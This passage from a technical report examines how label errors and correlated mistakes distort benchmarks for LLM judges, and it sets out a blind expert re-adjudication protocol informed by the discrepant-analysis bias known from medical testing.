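Judges' answers are generally correlated, though the amount varies between panels. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which makes them about as informative as 3.5 independent judges. A rough correction for pair Q would use 3.5 judges in the calculation instead of ten, reducing the evidence for a falling curve from seven to one to about two to one.

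Choosing only the best judges doesn't solve the problem of shared errors and may make it worse. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models make more similar errors when they are more accurate, and when they share a developer or a base architecture. This affects any evidence drawn from disagreement among the top ten judges. When *Nine Judges* kept only the best judge from each family, the panel's worth fell from 2.18 to 1.93.

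Judges with different designs can also make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) studied two models that return probabilities for a fixed set of answers and write no text. The study took each model's most confident errors on several sets of human ratings and checked what three ordinary judges had answered. The ordinary judges repeated 96.0% of one model's errors and 86.5% of the other's. If the mistakes had been independent, they would have repeated about half.

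These studies count an answer as an error when it contradicts the human label, so wrong labels inflate the correlations between judges. Suppose two judges are each right 97% of the time and make independent mistakes, on a benchmark where 5% of the labels are wrong. Both judges contradict nearly all of the wrong labels, so most of their recorded errors coincide, and the correlation between them is 0.59. For two judges that are right 90% of the time, it would be 0.25. More accurate judges would therefore look more correlated even if their mistakes were independent. Of the confident errors that Rao and Callison-Burch examined for the first of their two models, 72 were on items with several human ratings, and the raters had disagreed on 62 of those items.

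Bad labels can't account for all of the judges' shared errors, though. On the sentence comparisons where at least 80% of the 100 human annotators agreed, the nine judges still provided only as much information as 2.67 independent ones. So when strong judges fail the same pair, the label may be wrong or the judges may share a mistake, and you can't tell which from the response matrix alone.

### From a flag to a review

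Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate judges' accuracy and identify the mistakes they share. A benchmark maintainer could use pairs whose labels are beyond doubt, such as those settled by a word count or a proof. If the strong judges reject correct labels on trusted pairs where the wrong answer is long and polished, a flag on a similar pair deserves less weight.

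The scores are most useful for deciding which pairs to review first. A sensible review list would start with the pairs with the highest Δℓ, or the highest top-ten disagreement if the panel is small, and add the pairs that every judge failed, which Δℓ can't rank. It should also include a random sample of unflagged pairs, because that is the only way to estimate how many bad labels the flags missed.

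Flipping labels automatically would be a mistake even at 95% precision. When a trap causes a falling pattern, flipping would replace a correct label with the strong judges' shared error and then credit those judges for it. Flipping also wouldn't fix an ambiguous pair. The matrix of 1s and 0s doesn't include the two responses or the criterion, which determine whether a flagged pair is hard, ambiguous or mislabeled.

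## Having experts re-adjudicate the disputed pairs

In re-adjudication, qualified reviewers judge each disputed pair again without seeing the old label. Done carelessly, this can make a benchmark worse. Reviewers who know that several strong models reject a label will tend to reject it too, and a team that checks only the labels a judge disputes will overstate how good that judge is. The protocol below guards against both problems and borrows from annotation research and medical testing, where statisticians have argued about the second problem since the 1990s.

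### The protocol, step by step

1. Select the pairs. Take the disputed ones, then add a random control sample of the undisputed ones, meaning all the pairs that aren't on the disputed list. Mix the two groups so that reviewers can't tell them apart. Besides showing how many wrong labels the judges never disputed, the control sample exposes reviewers who find fault with everything, because most undisputed labels ought to survive.
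2. Hide the gold label, the judges' votes, and anything that hints at them, such as the names of the models that wrote the responses. Otherwise reviewers drift toward the verdict they have already seen.
3. Randomize the order of the two responses separately for each reviewer. A dataset that always stores the chosen response first gives the label away. And if every reviewer saw the same order, a shared habit of favoring the first response would look like independent agreement.
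4. Ask reviewers to solve the problem before they open the responses. For an open-ended prompt, they can write down what a good response has to contain. A reviewer who starts with a fluent wrong solution may check only whether the steps sound plausible. In the JudgeBench problem about the hawk, someone who has already worked out 209.1 m will see at once that both responses are wrong.
5. Give each pair to at least two experts in its subject, who work separately. One reviewer misses a lot, and a single verdict offers no way to measure agreement.
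6. Allow four verdicts: the first response is better, the second is better, there is no defensible winner, or the reviewer cannot tell. If the reviewer picked a winner, the person running the review compares it with the hidden label and records "label right" or "label wrong". If reviewers had to pick every time, about half of the truly arbitrary pairs would come back as mislabeled.
7. Send splits to a third reviewer, who decides before reading the others' reasons. This keeps a persuasive or senior colleague from settling the matter alone. If the third reviewer can't show why one of the verdicts is wrong, record the pair as ambiguous instead of taking a majority vote.
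8. Record the reason for every verdict and the time it took, and calculate agreement before the reviewers discuss anything. A reason such as "the prompt allows 30 words and this has 90" lets other people check the decision later. Agreement measured after a discussion would look better than it should.

Step 2 addresses what medical researchers call review bias. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies*, a critique of research on how well police officers recognize drug use, explains that when interpreting a result takes judgment, knowing another result pulls the interpretation toward it. In one of the studies, officers had to say what type of drug a person had taken, but they knew beforehand which types were possible. They could get some answers right by elimination, which made their method look more accurate than it was.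 Seeing that nine of ten judges picked the second response can similarly pull a reviewer toward picking it.

For step 5, *Frequency of discrepancies in retracted clinical trial reports versus unretracted reports* shows roughly how much one careful reader misses. Three scientists separately read 100 trial reports and looked for contradictions. Together with a senior colleague, they agreed on 479. Of these, 299 (62%) were spotted by only one of the three readers, and just 69 by all three. The average reader found 46% of the total, and the average pair of readers found 72%. Looking for a factual error in a long response is a similar task, so a single reviewer finding nothing wrong with the chosen response is only weak evidence that it has no errors.

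"No defensible winner" and "cannot tell" are worth keeping apart in step 6. If a reviewer understands the question and still sees no winner, that is evidence about the pair. A reviewer who cannot tell may only need a source or a more specialized colleague. A benchmark that dropped both kinds of pair as ambiguous would lose some of its best hard pairs, because the hardest questions leave reviewers unsure.

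### Why the undisputed pairs need checking too

Suppose a laboratory compares a new test for an infection with an older, imperfect one. Where the two disagree, it runs a more reliable test to see which was right, corrects the older test's mistakes, and recalculates the new test's accuracy. Statisticians call this discrepant analysis, or discrepant resolution. It misses any errors the two tests share, because the laboratory doesn't recheck the cases where they agree.

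*The discrepancy in discrepant analysis* (Hadgu, 1996) criticized the use of this method for DNA-based chlamydia tests, pointing out that it overstates accuracy even when a perfect test settles the disagreements. *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis* (Lipman and Astles, 1998) calculated the size of the bias and found that it usually favors the new test.

The US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* tells test makers not to correct their results by rechecking only the cases where two tests disagree. It works through an example with 220 people, in which a new test and an older one agree on 211 (95.9%). The laboratory rechecks the other nine with a definitive test and finds that the new test was right for eight of them. After the correction, the new test appears right for 219 people (99.5%).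 But both tests were wrong for seven of the 211 people on whom they agreed, so the new test was actually right for 212 (96.4%).

The same thing happens when a benchmark maintainer reviews only a judge's failures. In the earlier example, 50 of the 1,000 pairs have wrong labels, and the judge repeats half of the labeler's mistakes. The judge is right on 855 of the correctly labeled pairs and 25 of the mislabeled ones, so its true accuracy is (855 + 25) / 1,000 = 88.0%.

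The judge disagrees with 120 labels: 95 correct ones and 25 wrong ones. Experts review these 120 pairs without error and correct the 25 wrong labels. The judge now rightly gets credit for those 25 pairs, but it also keeps credit for 25 other pairs where it repeated the labeler's mistakes, because nobody reviewed them. Its new score is (855 + 25 + 25) / 1,000 = 90.5%.

Before the review, the judge matched 855 + 25 = 880 labels, which happens to be the number of pairs it judged correctly. Because of the wrong labels, 25 of its correct answers had been counted as wrong and 25 of its wrong answers as correct. The experts corrected only the labels that had lowered the score, so their review made the score less accurate even though they made no mistakes.

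The bias is worse for judges that share more of the labeler's mistakes:

| Wrong labels the judge repeats | True accuracy | Score on the original labels | Score after correcting only disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 50 | 90.5% | 85.5% | 90.5% |
| 25 of 50 | 88.0% | 88.0% | 90.5% |
| 50 of 50 | 85.5% | 90.5% | 90.5% |

(In every row, the judge is right on 855 of the 950 correctly labeled pairs.)

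All three judges end up with the same score, although one gets every mislabeled pair right and another gets them all wrong. In general, if e is the share of pairs with wrong labels and b is the judge's accuracy on those pairs, reviewing only the disagreements overstates the judge's accuracy by e(1 − b). A maintainer who reviewed only disagreements would therefore miss whether the judge picks the same wrong answers as the labeler, which is one of the more useful things to know about a judge.

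A higher score after such a review isn't evidence that the review was good. FDA notes that even a coin flip would improve the apparent agreement, since a case can move from disagreement to agreement but never the other way. If the maintainer tossed a coin for each of the 120 disputed pairs, about 60 labels would change in the judge's favor, and its score would rise to 94.0%.

The control sample in step 1 corrects this. FDA says an unbiased estimate requires a definitive test and a recheck of at least some of the cases where the results agree. Suppose the experts also review a random 220 of the 880 undisputed pairs and find six wrong labels. Each sampled pair represents four, so the estimate for all 880 is 24 wrong labels. Subtracting 24 from the 905 points leaves 881, which puts the judge's accuracy at 88.1%.

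That estimate is rough. Six errors in 220 pairs give a 95% confidence interval of about 11 to 51 wrong labels among the 880, so the judge's accuracy could be anywhere from 85.4% to 89.4%. A sample of 100 would be even less useful, because it has about a 1 in 20 chance of containing none of the 25 wrong labels. A maintainer who found none could rule out only error rates above about 3%.

A team that lacks the resources for a control sample can at least publish the disagreements without changing the scores. *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* did this for a test that detects several respiratory infections at once. The investigators used a third test to recheck 86 disagreements between the new test and the comparison test, and it matched the new test in 55 of them. They left the original classifications unchanged because they had used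 the third test only on disagreements and it could also be wrong.

### Telling mistakes from legitimate variation

Two experts can disagree without either being wrong. Asking experts to explain their labels, and reviewing those explanations later, helps separate legitimate disagreement from error. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) did this in two rounds in *VariErr NLI*. Four annotators first labeled 500 sentence comparisons, the same kind of task as in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, and explained each label, producing 1,933 explanations. In the second round, all four judged whether each explanation, including their own, supported its label.

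The procedure treats a label as an error if none of the annotators who gave it still accept their own explanation for it. If at least one of them does, the procedure counts the label as legitimate variation, even if a majority vote would have rejected it.

The same approach works for test pairs that split the reviewers. Suppose one reviewer of the bakery pair chose "Two Sisters Bread" because it mentions the owners, and another chose "Rise and Rye" because it is catchier. A week later, both still accept their own reason and probably each other's, so the pair is ambiguous. On the pair about the planet with the shortest day, a reviewer might have chosen Mercury "because it goes around the Sun fastest". On rereading this, the reviewer should easily see that the reason is about the length of a year and withdraw the verdict, so the reviewers can settle on the Jupiter response without a vote.

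Reviewers who recheck their own judgments are better at catching slips than false beliefs. Someone who thinks that Earth's shadow causes the Moon's phases will endorse that explanation again in the second round. This may matter little for sentence comparisons, which depend largely on how people read the words. For factual pairs, the third reviewer also has to check the reasons against a source or a calculation. If each reviewer stands by their own reason and rejects the other's, but the facts can settle the question, the pair needs more work before it can be called ambiguous.

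The second round takes time, so it makes sense to limit it to the pairs on which the experts disagreed. Removing names from the explanations and shuffling them helps, since people are probably more willing to reject a bad reason if they don't recognize it as their own.

### Who counts as an expert, and what a review costs

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) describes its reviewers in unusual detail. They were nine full-time analysts at a financial services company, based in the United States and Pakistan, each with at least a bachelor's degree in business or finance. They volunteered and did the work as part of their normal jobs, without extra pay, so the project had no separate review cost that another team could use for budgeting.

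The analysts wrote 160 finance questions with full answers. Each took about an hour, including checking, for a total of roughly four weeks of full-time work for one person. Krumdick and colleagues added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench and collected answers to all 200 from six models. Each of the 1,200 responses received three verdicts, each "Correct", "Incorrect" or "Not sure". The analysts did most of the grading, and Krumdick and colleagues helped with the MT-Bench questions. The resulting dataset is called VERDICTS.

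All three annotators agreed on "Correct" or "Incorrect" for only 54% of the responses, even though they could see a verified answer. Some of the disagreement probably came from a strict rule that one wrong part made the whole response wrong, since annotators could differ on what counted as wrong. Krumdick and colleagues dropped the 14% of responses on which the annotators reached no consensus or mostly answered "Not sure", and used the rest to make 604 test pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect response.

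They call the dropped 14% ambiguous, but an annotator may vote "Not sure" either because the response is debatable or because the annotator doesn't know the answer. In a conversation about pension plans, for example, one response got one "Correct" vote and two "Not sure" votes. The votes alone don't show whether accountants would disagree about the response or whether the two unsure annotators lacked knowledge that a pension specialist would have.

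A degree in a broad field may not qualify someone to judge narrow questions, such as how to treat leases under one accounting standard. A maintainer can test prospective reviewers by including some pairs whose answers are beyond doubt. Anyone who gets several of those wrong shouldn't decide the disputed pairs.

The grading instructions also differ from the protocol. Annotators saw the reference answer from the start and had to grade as if it were right, noting any suspected errors separately. This instruction makes sense when the reference has already passed several checks and the aim is to grade responses consistently, but it would be wrong for re-adjudication, where the answer key itself is in question. Before grading began, Krumdick and colleagues had found that 15 of the 40 GPT-4-written reference answers supplied with the MT-Bench questions were wrong or reached the right result by invalid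 reasoning. Annotators who graded against those references could have agreed perfectly and still graded responses incorrectly.

The published *No Free Labels* data include a time for each annotation but don't give the unit. If the unit is seconds, the median for the first 47 annotations is just under five minutes, and the longest took 46 minutes. One answer about an adjustable-rate mortgage received three verdicts of "Correct", after 43, 1,116 and 2,767 seconds. The longest time may include a break, but 43 seconds is hardly enough to check a mortgage calculation. Three matching verdicts don't necessarily represent three careful checks, which is a good reason to record times in step 8.

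Re-adjudicating a pair should take longer than grading one response against a known answer, since the reviewer has to solve the problem and read two responses. Fifteen minutes is a reasonable guess for moderately difficult material. At that rate, two experts reviewing the 120 disputed and 220 undisputed pairs in the earlier example would need a combined 170 hours. If they disagreed on a fifth of the pairs, a third reviewer would need another 17 hours. Having two experts review all 1,000 pairs would take 500 hours. The undisputed pairs, which serve as the control sample, account for almost two thirds of the time in the smaller review, which may be why teams are tempted to skip them.

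### A human decides where six models disagreed

Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, had a human settle labels that models had disputed. Their benchmark tests how well judges check citations, so each item is a single claim with a cited web page instead of a pair of responses. They started with a long report on 25 topics and planted errors in about 60% of its cited claims. For example, one altered claim describes a Taylor series as a finite sum and cites a calculus textbook that defines it as an infinite one.

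The report contains 624 claims with citations, and each needs one decision on whether the source is relevant to the claim and another on whether it supports the facts. Six models labeled all 1,248 decisions. They all agreed on 870 and disagreed on 378, of which 263 concerned relevance and 115 factual support. A single model dissented in 44% of the disputes, and the models split evenly in 12%.

A human reviewer examined all 1,248 decisions and chose the final label for the 378 disputed ones. On those, the six models matched the human between 38% and 85% of the time on relevance, and between 43% and 67% on factual support. Leung and colleagues give only these ranges, not each model's figure.

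Not all of those differences should be counted as model errors. One criterion for relevance was whether the source provides "supporting information" for the claim, which overlaps with the separate question about factual support. The models often disagreed with each other when a source was on the right topic but contradicted the claim, as the calculus textbook did. The human also seems to have used a more generous standard than the models. The final labels count 79.3% of the sources as relevant, while the eight judges that Leung and colleagues later tested accepted between 42.9% and 72.0%. Many of the relevance disputes were therefore probably ambiguous under the written rule, and rewriting the rule would have settled them more cleanly than one person's decision.

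The review also lacked some of the protocol's safeguards. The reviewer was examining the models' decisions, and Leung and colleagues describe no step that hid them. There was only one reviewer, so there is no agreement rate. The reviewer also checked the unanimous decisions, which avoids the main flaw of discrepant analysis, and confirmed all 870. But a person who can see that six models agree may not look very hard for a reason to overrule them. If the models were wrong in 2% of their unanimous decisions, about 17 of those labels would be wrong.

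Two of the six labeling models, GPT-5-mini and Claude Opus 4.6, were also among the eight judges tested. FDA guidance warns against comparing a test with a reference that uses the test's own results, because this favors the test. GPT-5-mini scored highest on relevance and Opus 4.6 on factual support, although Opus 4.6's lead was within the margin of error. Leung and colleagues don't think the overlap explains their findings on cost and quality. On the disputed cases, where the human chose the label, GPT-5-mini still led on relevance, but Opus 4.6 fell behind GPT-5.4-mini on factual support. This would fit with Opus 4.6 having benefited from helping to write the labels, but 115 cases are too few to be sure.

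### Using a model as the first reviewer

Expert time is the main cost, and having a model read the flagged items first can reduce it. Truong and colleagues have a model review each flagged question and write a short justification, so that the expert only has to check the model's reasoning. In an audit of 100 school mathematics questions from GSM8K, 98% of the questions that a model reviewer called invalid really were invalid.

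This is a strong result for school mathematics, but precision doesn't count the bad questions that the model approved. If experts never see those, the errors stay in the benchmark. A model reviewer should also do best on school mathematics, because it can easily solve the problems itself.

Krumdick and colleagues measured how a judge's agreement with human annotators depends on whether it can answer the question correctly itself. They used Cohen's κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. GPT-4o's κ was 0.78 on pairs from questions it had answered correctly and 0.30 on pairs from questions it had answered incorrectly. When it could consult a human-written answer, these values rose to 0.92 and 0.83.

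GPT-4o is an old model, and current ones can answer far more of these questions. But the pairs that reach re-adjudication are disproportionately ones that strong models struggle with, so a model reviewer is most likely to fail where the maintainer most needs help. Giving it a verified answer would fix much of this, and a person doesn't have to write that answer. In the same study, answers written by GPT-4o and verified by humans worked nearly as well as human-written ones, with a κ of 0.61 compared with 0.69. The verification is of little use, though, unless the verifier solves the problem independently.

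Experts may also defer to a well-written argument. A model can produce a confident, detailed case for either response in seconds, and an expert with 100 pairs to get through may accept it after a quick check for obvious mistakes. The expert's approval would then add little to the model's verdict, but the labels would still be described as human-checked.

Models are vulnerable to something similar. Krumdick and colleagues gave model judges reference answers edited to look right but contain an error. The judges' agreement with human annotators was κ = 0.21, compared with 0.46 when they had no reference and 0.50 when the reference answered an unrelated question. The judges were partly following instructions to grade against the reference, so the experiment doesn't show how far an expert would defer to a model's argument. But supplied arguments also sometimes swayed GPT-5.4 in Land and Bikel's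 audit, and review bias in medicine suggests that people can be swayed too.

It is safest for the expert to record a verdict before reading the model's argument. The expert may then notice a miscounted word or an overlooked line of code while reading the argument, and can change the verdict and note why. This saves less time than having the expert check only the model's reasoning, but it lets the maintainer count how often experts change their verdicts after reading the argument. If they nearly always switch to the model's verdict, even on trusted pairs where the model is wrong, the maintainer will know they are deferring to it.

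If there isn't enough money for that, the model can choose which pairs experts review first, as long as experts also review a random sample of the pairs it approved. Preferably, the model should not be one of the judges under test or a close relative of one. Otherwise it may approve the same wrong labels that the judge accepted, and those labels will still count in the judge's favor.

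## How many reported judge failures were label errors

The share of reported judge failures that were label errors varies widely between benchmarks. Li and colleagues re-examined the recorded failures of GPT-6 Astra, one of the strongest judges available in 2026. On one benchmark, the reviewers sided with GPT-6 against the label on 28 of its 32 failures. On another, they sided with GPT-6 on 2 of 24, upheld the label on 5, and couldn't name a winner on the other 17.

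### A blind review of two judges' failures

Li and colleagues compared GPT-6 with JEV, a far cheaper commercial judge that returns a probability for each option and writes no text. Their review covers 990 items: 400 pairs from RewardBench, the 350 JudgeBench pairs made from GPT-4o's responses, and 240 items from HaluEval, a test for unsupported claims. Each HaluEval item has a question, some evidence and a single answer rather than a pair, and the judge decides whether the evidence supports the answer.

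At least one of the two judges contradicted the label on 163 of the 990 items. The reviewers examined all 163 and 20 controls on which both judges had matched the label. They saw neither the labels nor the judges' verdicts, and a program had shuffled the order of the responses. For each pair, they could pick a response, accept both, reject both, or say they couldn't determine a winner. Li and colleagues count the last three as indecisive.

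The published counts separate the items that one judge failed from those that both failed. Regrouped by judge, they look like this (for RewardBench, the totals only narrow two of the columns to a range):

| Judge and benchmark | Recorded failures | Reviewers backed the label | Reviewers backed the judge | Indecisive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6, RewardBench | 26 | 4 to 9 | 7 to 12 | 10 |
| GPT-6, JudgeBench | 24 | 5 | 2 | 17 |
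| GPT-6, HaluEval | 32 | 3 | 28 | 1 |
| JEV, RewardBench | 31 | 14 to 19 | 5 to 10 | 7 |
| JEV, JudgeBench | 75 | 60 | 1 | 14 |
| JEV, HaluEval | 30 | 5 | 24 | 1 |

The two JudgeBench rows describe the same 350 pairs. JEV's failures are mostly real, since the reviewers upheld the label on 60 of 75. GPT-6 gets nearly all of those 60 right, so its shorter list of failures consists mainly of pairs without a clear winner. This is expected, because a stronger judge makes fewer real errors and flawed pairs should therefore make up a larger share of its reported failures. Here the flawed pairs are mostly ambiguous rather than mislabeled, as the reviewers reversed only 2 JudgeBench labels.

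Both judges failed 15 JudgeBench pairs, and the reviewers didn't pick a winner in ten of them. They accepted both responses in six, rejected both in two, and couldn't decide in two. The eight pairs where they accepted or rejected both responses are probably ambiguous. The other two may have been too difficult for the reviewers.

JudgeBench's labels held up best where a calculation or a program settles the answer. On pairs that only one of the judges had failed, the reviewers favored GPT-6 over JEV by 27 to 0 in reasoning, 9 to 0 in coding and 7 to 0 in mathematics, with only four indecisive verdicts across the three subjects. On the knowledge pairs, they favored GPT-6 by 14 to 1, with seven indecisive verdicts.

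On HaluEval, by contrast, both judges failed 26 items, and the reviewers sided with the judges on 24. In 23 of those, the label marked an answer as hallucinated although the evidence supported it. Such one-sided errors suggest a systematic cause, and Li and colleagues noticed elsewhere in the study that some HaluEval labels reject answers that mean the same as the correct one. Overall, the reviewers reversed 28 of the 240 labels, or 12%, compared with between 7 and 17 of 400 on RewardBench, or roughly 2% to 4%.

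A member of the research team, who knew the purpose of the study but not the labels, judged all 183 items. The plan called for a second person to judge them too, but Claude Fable 5.1 did this instead. Where the two agreed, the verdict stood. An author who had seen the overall results, but not the key for individual items, decided the 39 items on which they disagreed. No other person checked the items on which they agreed, so any mistake they shared would have gone uncorrected. The first reviewer and Fable agreed on 93% of the items on HaluEval and 84% on JudgeBench, but only 58% on RewardBench (κ = 0.29), so the two RewardBench rows depend heavily on one author's judgment.

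The reviewers also applied the study's own instructions, which for pairs combine correctness, valid reasoning, instruction following, relevance and safety, instead of the specific criterion behind each label. Under these broader instructions, they could reject a RewardBench label that is right under LLMBar's narrow rule. The table would then count a label error when only the standard had changed.

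The reviewers upheld 18 of the 20 control labels and were indecisive about the other two, both from JudgeBench, so they showed no sign of finding fault with everything. But 20 controls are too few to show how many wrong labels both judges had accepted. If 14% of the undisputed labels were wrong, a sample of 20 would still have about a 5% chance of including none. The table is therefore good evidence about the recorded failures but very weak evidence about the benchmarks' overall error rates.

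### Which sections attract the most flags

Land and Bikel cover far more pairs, and they report results for every section of four judge benchmarks. Their method flags a pair when its label is easier to explain by supposing that stronger models match it less often. These are the shares of pairs flagged:

| Benchmark | Flag rate by section |
|---|---|
| RewardBench | Chat 13%, hard chat 10%, safety 4%, reasoning under 1% |
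| RewardBench 2 | Precise instructions 21%, factuality 10%, focus 10%, math 9%, safety 7% |
| JudgeBench | Knowledge 14%, math 7%, reasoning 5%, coding 3% |
| RM-Bench chat | Easy 15%, normal 13%, hard 32% |
| RM-Bench code | Easy 10%, normal 12%, hard 12% |
| RM-Bench math | Easy 2%, normal 1%, hard 3% |
| RM-Bench safety | Easy 6%, normal 5%, hard 5% |

GPT-5.4 judged 81% of the flagged items and 3% of the unflagged ones to be mislabeled or subjective. If those proportions held in every section, about 28% of RM-Bench's hard chat pairs and about 5% of its hard math pairs would be mislabeled or subjective.

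These figures probably aren't equally reliable across sections, because some sections have much stronger flags than others. The items that Land and Bikel read themselves, which scored above 0.05, include 151 of the 199 flagged RM-Bench chat pairs but only 8 of the 23 flagged pairs in RewardBench 2's precise instruction section. The 21% for precise instructions is therefore less reliable than the 32% for hard chat. Some sections are also very small. JudgeBench's coding rate of 3% is one flagged pair out of 37.

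RM-Bench's hard chat section stands out because it compares shortened chosen responses with long rejected ones. The method flagged only 13% of the normal comparisons, which use the same prompts but responses in matching styles, so the shortening probably accounts for more than half of the flags in the hard section. Shortening was much less harmful in mathematics, where a brief solution can still contain the right answer.

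The flag rates for RM-Bench's code and math sections miss one kind of bad pair. Land and Bikel left 137 items out of the fit because the most common answer was tied or invalid, and 120 of them were RM-Bench code or math pairs. In one, the prompt asks whether a function is even, odd or neither, and both responses follow the same steps and correctly answer "even". Neither response is better, so a strong judge forced to choose would be marked wrong on about half of such pairs.

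In RewardBench's hard chat section, Land and Bikel flagged 8 of the 45 MT-Bench pairs (17.8%), whose labels rely on scores that GPT-4 gave the responses. They flagged between 4.0% and 6.7% of the pairs in the LLMBar groups, which the builders reviewed by hand under one narrow rule. These rates seem to use the stricter cutoff of 0.05, so they aren't comparable with the 10% in the table. With only 45 MT-Bench pairs, the true rate for that group could be from about 9% to 31%, but even the low end is above the rates for the LLMBar groups.

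This comparison counts against the idea that selecting pairs that judges get wrong always fills a benchmark with bad labels. Most of LLMBar's adversarial pairs survived a filter designed to keep pairs that ChatGPT got wrong, while the MT-Bench pairs, which GPT-4 scored, went through no such filter. The whole RewardBench section was also checked by hand, so the narrow rule behind the LLMBar pairs may have mattered more than the filter. The judges used for filtering in 2023 were also weak, which makes a filter less harmful.

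### The pairs that every model failed

Land and Bikel found 27 items that every chat model failed, 22 of which were mislabeled. These 27 items come from only 21 different prompts. Two prompts about escargot and one for a podcast script account for two items each, and one about a fraction accounts for four.

In 13 of the 15 RM-Bench hard chat comparisons among them, the chosen response is a single sentence. One task was to write a white paper on a hedge fund, and the chosen response describes the fund in one line. Another was to write a Java program that tests whether a number is a power of three, and the chosen response explains the trick but gives no code. The rejected responses have flaws, such as a mislabeled constant in the Java explanation, but they at least attempt the task.

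The math items are less clear-cut. In the fraction problem, which asks for 1 + 2/(3 + 4/5), all four chosen responses copy the expression wrongly but still reach the correct answer, 29/19. Land and Bikel count the labels as wrong because the rejected responses copy the expression correctly. A reviewer who cares only about the final answer might defend those labels. In three other math items, both responses reach the right answer and differ only in notation, so no model could have earned the point by being better at math.

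Requiring all of more than 100 models to fail selects very few items. Li and colleagues looked at a larger group, the 311 items out of 4,850 that at least ten of 13 other judges got wrong. GPT-6 and JEV each scored 9.6% on them. Every item offered two options, so guessing would have scored about 50%. The much lower score means that the judges usually chose the option labeled wrong, either because the label was incorrect or because the item misled nearly all of them. Li and colleagues consider many of these labels questionable, although their reviewers saw only the items in this group that were also among the 990.

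These 311 items also failed to separate a strong judge from a weaker one, which is what a hard subset is for. The items of middling difficulty did that much better:

| Other judges that got the item wrong, out of 13 | Items | JEV's accuracy | GPT-6's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,286 | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| 1 to 2 | 639 | 95.5% | 95.8% |
| 3 to 5 | 359 | 71.9% | 85.0% |
| 6 to 9 | 255 | 40.8% | 56.1% |
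| 10 to 13 | 311 | 9.6% | 9.6% |

GPT-6's lead was largest on the JudgeBench pairs in the two middle groups, at 29 and 42 points. Much of that lead reflects real judging ability, since the reviewers upheld most of the JudgeBench labels that JEV had failed. There are many sound hard pairs, but a builder who keeps only near-unanimous failures will discard most of them.

### An audit of pairs that divided the judges

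Tang and colleagues audited a random sample of 120 RankJudge pairs on which judges had disagreed, rather than one judge's failures. They found 17 ambiguous or noisy pairs, mostly among the hardest, or about 14% of the sample (95% confidence interval 9% to 22%).

In 11 of the 17 bad pairs, the flaw was that the assistant answered one reading of an ambiguous question instead of asking which was meant. This flaw accounts for 137 of the 703 pairs, so a random sample of 120 would contain about 23 of them. Roughly half of the audited pairs with this flaw were therefore bad. People can easily disagree about whether a question was unclear enough to need a follow-up.

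The automatic checks had missed this. The adherence check received 229 pairs with this flaw and rejected only 5. Judges also found this flaw the hardest to identify, and some of that apparent difficulty must come from label errors.

Dropping the hardest 5% of pairs can't have removed all the bad ones. At the audit's rate, the 583 unaudited pairs would contain about 83 bad ones. Tang and colleagues dropped 34 pairs, so even if all of them were bad, about 49 bad pairs would remain among the 652 they kept, or 7.5%. Some of these may record the right winner, but a judge also has to name the turn and the type, so even those pairs produce failures that aren't the judge's fault.

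The fine-tuning test gives weaker evidence than the audit. A small model trained on pairs from the easiest 60% scored more than twice as high as one trained on the same number of pairs from the hardest 20%.

Besides bad labels and difficulty, the test itself may have favored the easy group. Tang and colleagues tested on the clean pairs from the audit. Removing the bad pairs had taken out mainly hard ones, so the test resembled the easy training data. The hardest group probably also contained few invented answers and unnecessary refusals, the flaws judges identify most easily. A model that has hardly seen a flaw in training will struggle to name it. Training on hard pairs with verified labels would help separate these explanations, but Tang and colleagues didn't run that comparison.

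### Disputed facts and disputed proofs

Two studies of judges that assess single texts had different results. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2025) used a group of language models to flag suspicious labels in four datasets that test whether a text is consistent with its source, and in SummEval, a set of rated summaries. They found a substantial number of label errors, and correcting them significantly raised the models' reported performance. They conclude that many of the models' apparent mistakes were label errors.

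That agrees well with the HaluEval result, which concerns nearly the same task. The rise in scores is less persuasive on its own, because models helped choose which labels to question. This can inflate scores, as it does in discrepant analysis. The quality of the labels themselves matters more as evidence, and Nahum and colleagues also examined it by comparing annotations from experts, crowd workers and models.

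The other study gives more support to the human labels. Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, tested judges on 1,000 proofs of olympiad problems. Human experts had graded the proofs from 0 to 7, with 6 or above counting as a pass. Three inexpensive open models graded every proof with access to a reference solution. Under the strictest rule, a proof passed only if all three models passed it, and the result differed from the human decision on 121 proofs.

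GPT-5.5 then regraded 40 of the disputed proofs without seeing the human grade or the judges' scores:

| Type of dispute | Proofs regraded | GPT-5.5 sided with the judges | GPT-5.5 sided with the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges pass, human fails | 25 | 10 | 15 |
| Judges fail, human passes | 15 | 8 | 7 |
| Total | 40 | 18 | 22 |

GPT-5.5 sided with the human grader slightly more often overall, but the margin is small enough to be chance. (Grayzel writes that GPT-5.5 favored the human on both types of dispute, but in the counts the judges are ahead by one on the second.) The sample also contains too many disputes of the first type, which make up only 45 of the 121. If the sample rates held for all 121, GPT-5.5 would side with the judges on about 58 and with the human on about 63.

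This is still useful counterevidence, because GPT-5.5 gave the judges no advantage even though a model might be expected to share other models' mistakes. The result is also roughly what we would expect, since these judges disagreed with the human on 12% of proofs and probably made many errors of their own. The split between judge errors and label errors might have been different with a judge as accurate as GPT-6 was on JudgeBench.

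Some of the disputes came from the grading scale, not from anyone's error. The judges could give only 0, 1, 6 or 7 points. In 32 of the 45 cases where they passed a proof that the human failed, the human had given it 4 or 5, so a judge that agreed completely would have had to round down to 1 or up to 6. GPT-5.5 used the same scale. When it also failed these proofs, it gave 0 or 1 and was 2.9 points away from the human grade on average, so it often matched the human's decision but not the assessment behind it.

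Other disputes were about the marking rules, such as whether a proof may cite a classical theorem without proving it. The benchmark has a marking scheme for each problem, but Grayzel didn't give it to the judges. A clearer shared rule might have settled some of these cases without anyone having to decide whether the human or the judges were right.

### Which hard subsets are most affected

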